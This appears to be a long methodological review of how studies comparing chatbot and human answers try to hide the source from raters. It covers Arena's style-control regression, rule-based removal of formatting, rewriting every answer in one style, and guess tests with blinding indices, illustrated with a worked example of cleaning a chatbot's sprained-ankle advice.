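Style control also applies the same coefficient for each feature to every vote on a leaderboard, although the French results suggest that the coefficient's value depends on the situation. In votes cast after a single question, an increase of one standard deviation in bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in votes cast after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people ignore bold type. Bold had a positive association for most kinds of task, including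 summaries, explanations and advice. For translations, where bold type has little use, the estimate was negative, but its margin of error included zero. An average coefficient will therefore correct some models' scores too much and others' too little, depending on the kind of question each model mostly gets.

Raters also differ in how much they value length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who reanalysed the poem ratings, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated chatbots' answers to their own questions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that length, formatting and refusals were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of qualities that people had been asked about, such as factual accuracy, though those measures may have been too crude to pick up what people meant by accuracy. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments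 gave length less weight, so their ratings reflected a real difference in taste. Subtracting the average preference for length from everyone's votes would therefore be wrong for many raters.

The method has a more basic problem in a comparison between a doctor and a chatbot, because it needs pairs of answers in which each side is sometimes longer, or at least in which the length gap varies a good deal. Arena has plenty of these, but in the Reddit study even the physicians' longer answers were generally shorter than ChatGPT's. A regression would therefore have very few examples from which to estimate how raters would judge equally long answers, and the result would depend heavily on assuming that length has the same effect across a range with almost no data. Borrowing Arena's coefficient wouldn't solve this, because it comes from different people voting on different texts.

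### How Arena uses style control now

Arena's *FAQ* says that the site still adds style control to the Bradley-Terry model and counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. Arena was publishing both raw and style-controlled rankings in July 2026, when Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with the French rankings. Publishing both lets readers see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

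Arena doesn't apply style control everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena's researchers noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on answers from chatbots that search the web. They switched the search leaderboard's default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while they studied the difference, which implies that style control was the default on at least some of the other leaderboards. No changelog entry up to October 2026 reverses the decision, and Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that the changelog has recorded all changes of method since July 2025.

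In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles and found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. The regression now includes a feature for each bias that works like the features for length and Markdown.

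### Liking a style or recognising a chatbot

Users may have favored models from the same company because they preferred a style they had got used to, or because they recognized the company's style and stayed loyal to the company. Arena's correction removes this advantage in either case.

Style control has the same ambiguity. Sun and colleagues showed that each model uses Markdown in its own way, so the features in the regression are also clues to the source. If voters didn't care about bold type, but many liked ChatGPT and recognised it by its bold phrases, answers with more bold type would win more often. The regression would then give bold type a positive coefficient, just as it would if voters liked bold type itself. The coefficient combines format preference, usefulness and brand loyalty, and we can't tell from the votes how much each contributes.

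The adjustment also can't correct for recognition based on features it doesn't count, such as wording, which was enough for Sun and colleagues' classifier to identify models. If voters recognise Claude by a phrase it often uses and vote for it as a result, those extra wins remain in its score after style control. Adding more features would catch more of this, but word choice also affects how well an answer explains something, so each added feature risks removing more of the score that reflects quality.

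Arena discards votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name. Its researchers use a language model to find these conversations, which accounted for less than 4% of all votes in July 2025. The filter would not catch a user who recognised a model from its layout and never mentioned it.

An experiment could separate what raters think of bold type from its use as a clue to who wrote an answer. Researchers would tell every rater who wrote each answer, then randomly show some raters the answer with bold type and others the same answer without it. Because the raters would already know the source, any difference in their scores would have to come from liking the bold type or finding it useful. Repeating the experiment without the names would show how much more bold type matters when raters can also use it to identify the chatbot.

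## How is formatting removed or standardised before rating?

Style control adjusts scores after people have voted. Researchers can also change the texts before anyone rates them, which is more practical in a study with a few dozen answers and too few votes for a regression. Many clean the texts by removing or standardising surface features according to fixed rules, without rewording them. The lightest cleaning deletes a sentence or two, and the heaviest turns every text into plain paragraphs. Heavier cleaning hides more clues to the source but is also more likely to damage the advice.

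### From disclaimers to plain paragraphs

*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's and oncologists' replies to cancer patients. The researchers deleted only disclaimers and advice to consult a professional, and only from the chatbot's replies.

A panel of oncologists then rated the replies for safety, among other things. Advice to see a doctor may be what makes a reply to a cancer patient safe, so deleting it could have lowered the safety ratings. When patients wanted help with a treatment decision, the panel judged 98.5% of the doctors' replies safe and 97.2% of GPT-4's. The gap wasn't statistically significant and came to only 26 replies out of 1,893, so the deletions could account for all of it even if they made very few replies unsafe.

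In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, Çalık and Akkus (2025) removed all emojis before showing people pairs of chatbot answers, one from a model they had trained to sound more human and one from the original model. People chose the retrained version's answer as more human about 90% of the time for two models and 80% for a third.

Removing emojis kept voters from learning to identify a model by them. But the original models also tended to write phrases like "I am just a language model", and Çalık and Akkus don't report deleting those. Such phrases arguably belong in a vote on which answer sounds more human, but leaving them in a blinded comparison of quality would make deleting the emojis pointless, because they also reveal the model.

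Researchers can also delete Markdown symbols but keep the layout they produce. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had surgeons score 110 answers from five chatbots to patients' questions about vascular disease and surgery. The researchers removed product names, Markdown symbols and bullet characters. They kept headings and paragraph breaks, and used line breaks or indentation to separate list items. This left cues such as the number of headings, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have recognised a model's style or formatting.

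A template standardises the appearance of whatever remains. Kara and Işık (2026), in *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, used the same font, spacing and heading style for 90 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about recovery from back surgery. They kept each model's wording, paragraphs, lists and headings. One author prepared the texts, the other checked them against the originals, and neither rated them. ChatGPT's answers were still shorter, averaging 294 words compared with 462 and 445 for the other two models, so a rater could probably have picked out many of them at a glance.

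*Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording* describes a stricter template for discharge instructions from an emergency eye clinic. GPT-5's text and the clinician's had the same section headings, and the researchers aimed for 130 to 150 words in each. They replaced phrases that would reveal the writer, such as "as your doctor" and "as an AI", with neutral ones. They also allowed small layout changes to the clinician's text, such as splitting a sentence or adding bullets. Standardising can therefore add structure to the human text as well as remove it from the chatbot's.

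Correcting spelling and capitals probably changes human text more than chatbot text. Ng, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?*, had chatbots impersonate ten real people, then asked each person's acquaintances which of two answers that person had written. Before the test, they corrected the spelling and standardised the capitals and word spacing. The most convincing chatbot fooled the acquaintances 48.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

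The chatbot might have fooled fewer people if they had seen the original typing, because a friend who never uses capitals is easy to recognise. Correcting the typing makes sense when testing whether a chatbot can reproduce someone's ideas, but much less sense when testing whether it could pass for that person in a text message.

Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, made similar corrections to conversations with a person and with Blender, a Facebook chatbot, so that formatting would not reveal which was which. Blender's turns were still longer, averaging 16.4 words against the person's 11.6. The researchers also presented both conversations to the judges as chatbot conversations. If the judges believed this, any general dislike of chatbots would affect both sides and largely cancel out. However, the method requires deceiving the judges,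 and it stops working if they realise that one "chatbot" is a person.

Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, went furthest by removing the structure altogether. They studied hospital incident reports that nursing supervisors had either typed themselves or dictated to an AI system. The system drafted a report under four standard headings, and the supervisor edited it. Two reviewers scored 150 reports without knowing how they were produced, but the headings, if kept, could have revealed which ones were AI-assisted.

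The researchers took 60 of the reports, deleted the headings, labels and dividing lines, and turned the rest into plain paragraphs. They checked automatically for leftover structure. Someone who wasn't rating the reports then renumbered and reordered them, and the same two reviewers scored them again.

On a five-point quality scale, the AI-assisted reports led by 0.53 points in the full set and by 0.25 in the plain-paragraph set. Their lead on a completeness checklist shrank proportionally much less, from 1.95 points to 1.70, which makes sense because the facts remain when headings are removed.

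The smaller quality lead doesn't mean that half of the original lead was bias, because the two figures come from different sets of reports and the quality scale includes organisation and ease of understanding, which headings can actually improve. Comparing the two scores for the same 60 reports would give a better estimate of how much the headings mattered.

None of these studies reports removing emojis, parentheses and line breaks together. Francia and colleagues removed emojis and punctuation from the phishing messages, but for a classifier rather than for human raters. A statement that formatting was removed can mean anything from deleting a few asterisks to flattening every list, and readers can't judge the blinding without knowing what was removed.

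### Controlling length and layout in the prompt

Researchers can avoid some cleaning by asking the chatbot for text with the right format and length. This is especially useful for length, because shortening a finished answer means deciding what to cut.

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, compared GPT-4's answers with columnists' answers, with and without a length limit. They took 50 questions about social dilemmas from ten advice columns and removed phrases such as "I am a chatbot" and "I am an advice columnist" from the answers. About 400 people each read one question with both answers. GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142. Participants tended to find GPT-4's answers more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and better overall.

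For a second survey of about 400 people, Howe and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer each question in fewer words than the columnist had used. Its answers averaged 143 words, and participants again preferred them on all five measures. Length therefore can't be the only reason for the preference, though it may have contributed in the first survey.

Length doesn't seem to have revealed the source either. When the researchers asked which answer a computer had written, 54% of participants were right in the first survey and 49% in the second, and neither figure differed significantly from guessing. Each participant saw only one pair, so nobody could learn that the longer answers came from GPT-4. Raters who see many pairs might find length more revealing.

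GPT-4's average answer length in the second survey was slightly above the columnists', so it didn't always keep to the limit. Researchers can ask again when an answer is too long, but they should report doing so, because choosing among several attempts may also change the quality of the answers.

A length limit also changes what the study tests. If the Reddit researchers had limited ChatGPT to the physicians' average length, it would have had to drop most of its text, including some of the advice. Most patients who use ChatGPT don't set such a limit. Howe and colleagues set no limit in their first survey because they considered choosing a suitable length part of the task. Running versions with and without a limit let them test GPT-4's usual answers and check whether the preference depended on length.

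Freeburg found that asking a model for plain text removes nearly all Markdown but not always the em dashes. The model can also use "first" and "then" to keep steps apart in a paragraph, while a cleaning program only deletes the bullets. But the request could affect the content, for example if the model gives fewer steps when it can't use a list. Freeburg counted symbols and didn't ask anyone to rate the essays, so the counts don't show whether raters would score the plain versions differently.

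Researchers who collect new human answers can give the human writers the same instructions as the chatbot. If only the chatbot has to write 100 words of plain prose, the instructions may create a new difference between the human and chatbot answers.

### Cleaning one answer, rule by rule

Suppose an adult asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and a chatbot gives this invented answer, shown with its Markdown symbols:

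```
**Treating a sprained ankle**

- Rest the ankle and keep it raised
- Hold wrapped ice on it for up to 20 minutes
- If it hurts, take paracetamol (500-1000 mg, up to 4 times in 24 hours)
- ❌ Hot baths for the first two days

See a doctor if you can't put weight on it.
```

The table shows what each cleaning rule would do to the original answer.

| Rule | What it hides | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
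| Delete advice to see a doctor | The chatbot's habit of referring people elsewhere | The patient loses the warning about a possible fracture |
| Delete emojis | The red cross, which few doctors would type | "Hot baths for the first two days" now looks like a recommendation |
| Delete Markdown symbols | The asterisks and the hyphens in front of each step | If the rule deletes every hyphen, the dose becomes "5001000 mg" |
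| Use one font and heading style | The bold heading | Very little |
| Correct capitals, spacing and spelling | Nothing, because the chatbot made no mistakes | Nothing here, but a spelling checker could change the name of an unfamiliar drug |
| Delete parentheses and what is in them | The parentheses | The patient no longer knows how much to take |
| Delete line breaks | The list | "For up to 20 minutes If it hurts" runs two steps together |

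If a researcher applied every rule to the answer, the rater might see this:

> Treating a sprained ankle Rest the ankle and keep it raised Hold wrapped ice on it for up to 20 minutes If it hurts, take paracetamol Hot baths for the first two days

A doctor rating this answer would have good reason to mark it down, because it gives no dose, seems to recommend hot baths and doesn't mention when to get help. The researcher caused all three problems, but they would lower the chatbot's rating.

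The order of the rules can matter too. Once the researcher deletes the line breaks, a capital letter is often the only sign of a new step. If the researcher then corrects the capitals, "If it hurts" becomes "if it hurts", and raters can no longer tell whether the pain is a reason to use ice or to take paracetamol.

More careful rules would keep the advice intact. The researcher could put a full stop after each list item before joining the lines, replace parentheses with commas, and delete hyphens only at the start of a line. A red cross could become the word "avoid", and the advice to see a doctor could stay:

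> Treating a sprained ankle. Rest the ankle and keep it raised. Hold wrapped ice on it for up to 20 minutes. If it hurts, take paracetamol, 500-1000 mg, up to 4 times in 24 hours. Avoid hot baths for the first two days. See a doctor if you can't put weight on it.

Even these rules need checking. If another answer contained "❌ Don't take hot baths", replacing the cross with "Avoid" would produce "Avoid Don't take hot baths". The replacement also goes slightly beyond cleaning because it changes the wording.

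The careful version still sounds more like a chatbot than a busy doctor, who might write "rest, ice, paracetamol, xray if you can't walk on it". Correcting "xray" would make the two answers a little more alike, but the doctor's would still be much shorter and leave out the dose. A cleaning rule can't remove those differences, and it shouldn't if the study is meant to measure which answer gives better advice.

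### One-sided cleaning and leftover clues

Researchers often edit only the chatbot's text because they expect the telltale signs to be there. *Validation of the safety, empathy and utility of a large language model* compares human replies with those of Hazel, a chatbot for parents of autistic and neurodivergent children. Hazel often began with phrases such as "Thank you for sharing" and ended with encouragement or a question. The researchers deleted the first and last one to three sentences of every Hazel reply, which also made the replies closer in length to the human ones.

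They wanted the evaluator to judge clinical usefulness rather than empathy, so losing the encouragement was partly intentional. But a closing question that invites a parent to say more can also be clinically useful, and a reply without its opening and ending may seem abrupt. It would have been fairer to delete greetings and closing remarks from the human replies too.

The same rule can affect chatbot and doctor answers differently. For example, deleting everything in parentheses would harm the answers of a chatbot that puts doses there much more than those of a doctor who doesn't use parentheses. Researchers can detect this by counting how many words each rule removes from each source. If a rule removes an average of 30 words from the chatbot's answers and none from the doctor's, they should check what information was lost.

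Cleaning can also add clues. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) built a collection of 12,000 short texts about disasters to test software that detects AI writing. Half were human posts and lightly proofread copies of them, and a language model wrote the other half from the same facts. Some of the model's texts imitated reposts, which begin with "RT" (for "retweet") and a user's name. Zhou and Zhan removed names that appeared only in the AI texts, which left a stray "RT" in some of those texts. The stray "RT" appeared in 10.8% of the AI texts and 0.0% of the human ones.

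A reader who labelled every text with a stray "RT" as AI and all the others as human would be right only about 55% of the time overall, but almost always right about the texts that had one.

Human posts could also be recognised by their mentions of other users. Zhou and Zhan replaced the remaining user names with a placeholder, but this still showed that a post mentioned someone. The placeholder appeared in 43% of the original human posts and only 6% of the AI texts.

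Zhou and Zhan measured how much these surface differences could help a detector. They used a simple classifier with only seven features, including length, hashtags, placeholders and the stray "RT", to distinguish original human posts from factual AI texts. Its AUROC was 0.784, where guessing gives 0.5, and "RT" had the most weight.

They then removed the stray markers, placeholders, hashtags and long dashes from every text and retrained a more sophisticated detector. Its AUROC for the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594, so it lost about 60% of its advantage over guessing. These results come from software and don't show how many human raters would notice a stray "RT", but someone who reads a hundred texts might well notice it.

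Earlier checks had also found that many texts began with leftover database labels, such as "earthquake", and that a faulty search pattern had handled web links inconsistently. Zhou and Zhan corrected both problems, and they found the stray "RT" by counting surface features separately for each kind of text. Researchers can count features in the same way in their cleaned answers before showing them to raters. Counting won't catch a missing dose or a reversed warning, so someone also needs to compare the cleaned answers with the originals, as Kara and Işık did.

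Some clues remain because researchers don't think to look for them. In *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients* (2026), Lu, Cao and colleagues compared six chatbots' answers about macular degeneration, an eye disease. They removed names, logos and time stamps but kept the references so that raters could judge how well each answer cited its sources. Some links contained tracking codes, which websites use to see where visitors came from, and the researchers acknowledge that these may have identified the chatbot. They could have deleted the codes and kept the rest of each link.

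Even perfect rules for removing formatting leave most of the wording in place. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a program deleted the citations, but raters could still tell 98.5% of the time whether a model had used clinical guidelines. Sun and colleagues' classifier also identified chatbots by their words in text without Markdown. To hide such clues, researchers have to rewrite the answers.

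## Can rewriting every answer in one style hide the source?

Rewriting can sometimes hide the source from human raters, but an answer's content can still reveal it. In style normalisation, a person or a language model rewrites every text in one style. This can remove telltale phrases that fixed cleaning rules miss, but rewording a sentence can also accidentally change the advice.

### Research ideas from people and from an AI

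Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, used style normalisation to compare research ideas. They gave 49 researchers in language processing ten days each to write up one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The AI was a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looked up related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic, threw out near-duplicates and ranked what was left. Reviewers saw ideas from three conditions, with 49 in each: the researchers' ideas, the AI's top-ranked ideas, and AI ideas that Si chose by hand. (The two AI conditions shared 17 ideas.)

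The researchers picked from seven topics, and the AI supplied a matching idea on the same topic for each one. Both received the same worked example and filled in the same template, which had sections for a title, problem, motivation, method, experiment plan, test cases and fallback plan.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the template's style. Its prompt, printed in an appendix to the paper, allowed changes only to wording and formatting. The model was instructed to follow rules for section numbers, indentation, bullets and blank lines, and to replace informal vocabulary with more formal words. It was also instructed to keep all examples and clarifications in brackets, so a dose in parentheses would stay in the text.

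One instruction deliberately changed the content by requiring the model to replace any version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA with LLaMA-3. An old model name might have made a proposal look dated, so the change probably hid a clue to the proposal's source, but it also fixed a small flaw.

Expert judges who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Si and colleagues call this test "small-scale", and the main text doesn't say how many judges or proposals it involved. With only ten judgments, for example, a 50% score would be compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

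Length probably remained as a clue. The human proposals averaged 902 words and the AI's top-ranked ones 1,186, and a model that rewrites them without adding or dropping details can't change that difference much. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, a judge who labeled every proposal over about 1,040 words as AI would have been right about 72% of the time. Either the judges didn't use length or the test was too small to show that they did.

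Si, the first author, compared each rewritten human proposal with the original to make sure nothing was missing. This guards against the most obvious unfairness, a rewrite that damages the human ideas. The paper doesn't describe the same check for the AI's proposals, so the model could have made a vague AI idea clearer without anyone noticing. Reviewers still complained that AI ideas were vague, so it can't have fixed them all. Si had also expected the AI to win, while the other two authors expected no difference, so it would have been better to have the rewrites checked by someone who had made no prediction.

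The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84, the AI's top-ranked ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked ones 5.81. The AI's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The top-ranked AI ideas averaged 4.85 overall against 4.68 for the human ideas, which was not a significant difference, and scored slightly lower for feasibility.

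Because of the rewriting, neat bullets or a chatty tone are unlikely to explain the lead in novelty, so the result is better evidence about the ideas themselves than a comparison of the original write-ups would have been. But nobody scored the originals, so we can't tell how much the rewriting changed the result. The AI's proposals were also longer, which may have impressed reviewers. And the human ideas weren't the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

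### Did the AI's lead last?

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

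| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead to the human ideas because their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead wasn't significant when each idea counted once. It was significant in excitement, effectiveness and overall score when each of the 181 reviews counted separately. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so the first analysis is safer.

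The follow-up also hid the AI's style more thoroughly than any prompt could, because researchers wrote the papers for both the AI and human ideas. It doesn't establish that the AI's original lead came from its writing, because reviewers also had experimental results to judge for the first time. Their comments focused on performance, missing comparisons and weak experiments. One AI proposal had excited reviewers with a plan to have native speakers assess the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human assessment. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, though excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions.

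So the lead's disappearance is poor evidence that the style normalisation failed, because even a fair comparison of proposals can favour ideas that sound better than they turn out to be.

### A cardiologist as editor, and twelve imaginary fellows

A person can do the rewriting instead. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven chatbots and five early-career heart specialists 12 emergencies that could arise during treatment of a heart attack. A cardiologist then edited the chatbots' answers to match the physicians' style, removing disclaimers and conversational filler. According to the paper, the editor did not add, delete or correct any clinical information.

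An editor who knows the field can see when a small change of wording would alter the treatment, which is an advantage over a program that deletes symbols. But this editor worked only on the chatbots' answers, knew that chatbots had written them, and might have unintentionally tidied a muddled answer or cut a useful caution. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that the editing could have affected emphasis.

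The researchers told the 30 evaluators, all experienced heart specialists, that the study compared "twelve fellows with varying lengths of experience" and didn't mention AI. If every evaluator believed this, *a* and *h* in the earlier formula would both be zero, and opinions about chatbots couldn't affect the gap. Evaluators could attribute an odd style to an unusual trainee, while raters who expect some AI answers would probably suspect a chatbot.

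Evaluators who believe the cover story can still prefer one style over another. The story may also change the standard they apply, since someone marking a trainee's answer might forgive a gap that would be alarming in a medical product. The evaluators gave written consent, but the study description they were given didn't mention AI. Researchers who use such a story also can't ask evaluators about AI until the scoring is over, because the question would suggest that AI was involved.

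Rewriting the answers in one style may not have hidden their source. Evaluators saw the twelve answers side by side, and the researchers had asked the chatbots, but not the physicians, to reason step by step. Cicek and colleagues concede that experienced evaluators may have detected AI style, and they didn't analyse whether such suspicion affected the scores.

ChatGPT averaged 87.4 out of 120 and the physicians 80.7, though one physician scored 98.5, well above every chatbot. The confidence interval for the difference between the averages ran from about zero to 13.4 points, so even a slight bias from the editing could decide whether ChatGPT's lead is statistically significant.

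### What a model changes when it rewrites human text

Most studies have too many answers for a specialist to edit by hand, so a language model is the practical choice. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 human-written personal stories under three prompts. When the prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, each of the 13 measures of style moved in the same direction for all three models. Contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

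The models therefore added dashes, one of the best-known signs of chatbot text, to people's writing. This might help in a blinded comparison, since dashes can't identify the chatbot if both sides have them. But the common style would then be close to a chatbot's own, and the human writers would have lost more of their voice. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32%.

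Rewriting can also change meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' own revisions of their 86 essays about self-driving cars with revisions by three models. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes that tended to push the essays the same way, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

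In one essay, a student concluded that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite, but kept the conclusion. A rater who saw only the edited version would reasonably blame the student for the contradiction.

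The models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes. But without the comments, the models changed the emotional language even more.

Van Nuenen's results on meaning are more reassuring. A program that scores the similarity of two texts gave the stories and their rewrites an average of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same program, among others, to show that meaning had shifted. Both results can be true, because a rewrite can stay much closer to its original than to an unrelated text and still shift in the same direction as every other rewrite. Neither result shows whether a rewrite kept a particular dose or warning.

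Someone has to check whether the rewriting changed any details. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, did this for 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite chatbot text so that detection software takes it for human. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quotations, but ten of the tools altered numbers or names in at least a fifth of the documents.

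These tools aim to fool detectors, so a careful research prompt should do better. An open model whose prompt told it to keep every fact lost 2.0% to 2.8% of the numbers in government texts, depending on the version. That sounds low, but at the same rate a study of 100 medical answers with three numbers each would end up with between six and nine wrong or missing numbers. (The check was strict, and counted "twenty years" in place of "two decades" as a change.)

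Rewriting can also change how the writer comes across. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a model rewrote people's texts, classifiers more often labeled the writers as older and as having stronger moral concerns. If human raters form similar impressions, they might trust a young doctor's reply more after it has been rewritten.

### What still gives the source away

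Even a thorough rewrite leaves clues in the content. When Sun and colleagues had another language model rephrase or translate chatbots' answers, a classifier could still identify the original chatbot more than 90% of the time. It also did much better than chance when the answers were summarized. One chatbot may go into more depth or make different points than another, and a faithful rewrite has to keep those differences. However, this classifier only had to distinguish chatbots from one another, not from people.

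Having a chatbot rewrite only the human answers may also leave a gap between them and the chatbot's own. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), language models rated how AI-like paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.47, AI-edited ones 6.85 and fully generated ones 8.44. These averages are rough, because there were fewer than 40 paragraphs of each kind and one model rated the generated text the least AI-like.

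Rewriting the chatbot's answers to sound human can overshoot. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose that went past the human range on several features of style. A rater could then spot the chatbot by its exaggerated human traits.

### Which side does the rewrite help?

In the sprained ankle example, the busy doctor's reply was "rest, ice, paracetamol, xray if you can't walk on it". A faithful rewrite would be:

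> Rest the ankle, apply ice and take paracetamol. Have an X-ray if you can't walk on it.

The human's rewritten answer reads much better, although the advice is the same. The chatbot's answer was already in full sentences, so rewriting would improve it very little. This correction is fair in a study of medical knowledge, but in a study of which message patients would prefer, it hides a real fault in the human's answer.

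A less careful model might write "apply ice for up to 20 minutes", because such advice usually includes that limit. Raters would then credit the doctor with a detail that the model added. If the doctor had typed 5000 mg of paracetamol instead of 500, the model might correct the dose, and raters would never see the dangerous mistake.

Rewriting can also damage the human answers. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. A doctor who writes "I'd get that looked at" may sound warmer than a rewrite that says "medical assessment is advisable", and that loss would matter in a study of empathy. A chatbot's answer would probably lose less, because it is already close to the style that models tend to produce.

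Rewriting both sides solves part of the problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show why, using reward models, which are programs that score answers by what people are likely to prefer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if opening with a vowel had lowered the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly showed that the first letter made no difference.

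The same method could help measure the effect of bullet points. A model would turn a bulleted answer into prose and then turn that prose back into bullets, and raters would compare the two rewrites rather than one rewrite and the original. This works only if the model makes the same unrequested changes in both directions. It might not, since turning prose into bullets can easily drop a "because" or an "unless". Reber and colleagues tested reward models, so we don't yet know how well the method works with human raters.

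Rewriting both the human and the chatbot answers can still change their content, so someone has to compare each rewrite with its original. The checker should look for additions and corrections as well as losses, preferably without knowing which answers came from the chatbot. A program like the one Wang, Zhu and Chen used can detect a changed dose, but it would have missed the reversed argument about self-driving cars because no number, name or quotation was altered.

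Researchers can also repeat the comparison with a second rewriter. If the chatbot wins when one model rewrites the answers and loses when another does, the result depends on the rewriter. If the results agree, it could still be because both models alter text in similar ways. Van Nuenen's three models came from different companies and still changed the stories in the same direction. A better test would be to have a person rewrite a sample of the answers from both sides and see whether raters reach the same verdict.

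## How can a study tell whether its blinding held?

The most direct check is a guess test, in which researchers ask raters to name the source of texts they have scored. If the raters are nearly always right, the blinding failed. If they do no better than chance, it may have held, but many guess tests are too small to rule out substantial recognition. A correct guess also doesn't show what the rater based it on. One rater may spot a chatbot by its bullet points, while another may assume a chatbot wrote an answer because it seems bad.

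### Setting up a guess test

Researchers should test the same raters who gave the scores, because people differ so much in how well they recognise chatbot text. They can also try the test on other people before the study starts, while there is still time to clean the texts more thoroughly. Early checks like this can reduce the risk of unblinding in the main study, according to the EQUATOR Network's *20b. How blinding was achieved*, part of the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials.

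If raters are asked to guess who wrote a text before they finish scoring, they may start looking for chatbots in the remaining texts. Jiang, Sun and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, locked the scores first so that guessing could not affect them. They then showed the two doctors who had done the rating some of the answers again and asked which chatbot had written each one. However, a rater who rereads an answer to identify its source may notice clues that they missed the first time.

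When a study asks raters to guess the source of a text, the answer options should match the belief that could bias their scores. Raters should choose between a person and an AI if the concern is that they dislike AI, or name the brand if the concern is brand loyalty.

Researchers disagree about whether to offer "don't know" as well. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) describes a heart trial in which 29% of patients at one hospital chose it and 72% at another, although the question was the same. Petroff and colleagues think the difference came from how staff and patients talked to each other. They recommend dropping the option, since anyone with no idea can pick at random. But some people may then skip the question.

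One compromise is to allow "don't know" and then ask those participants to guess anyway, as a 1994 trial of a cholesterol drug did. According to figures in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025), 48% of the "don't know" patients on the drug guessed that they were taking it, and 44% of those on the placebo also guessed the drug. These similar rates suggest that most of them really didn't know.

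If each source contributes the same number of texts, a rater guessing at random would be right 50% of the time with two sources and 20% with five. If the numbers are unequal, a rater can score higher without recognising anything. In the essay study at a medical school, a grader who called every answer a student's would have been right 71% of the time. Counting "don't know" as an error lowers the score that guessing would produce. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion about chance scores by publishing the full table of guesses, showing how many texts from each source raters attributed to each possible source.

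### Turning guesses into an index

A blinding index measures how far the guesses depart from chance. Drug researchers mostly use two, the James index from 1996 and the Bang index from 2004.

Researchers calculate the Bang index separately for each source:

Bang index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

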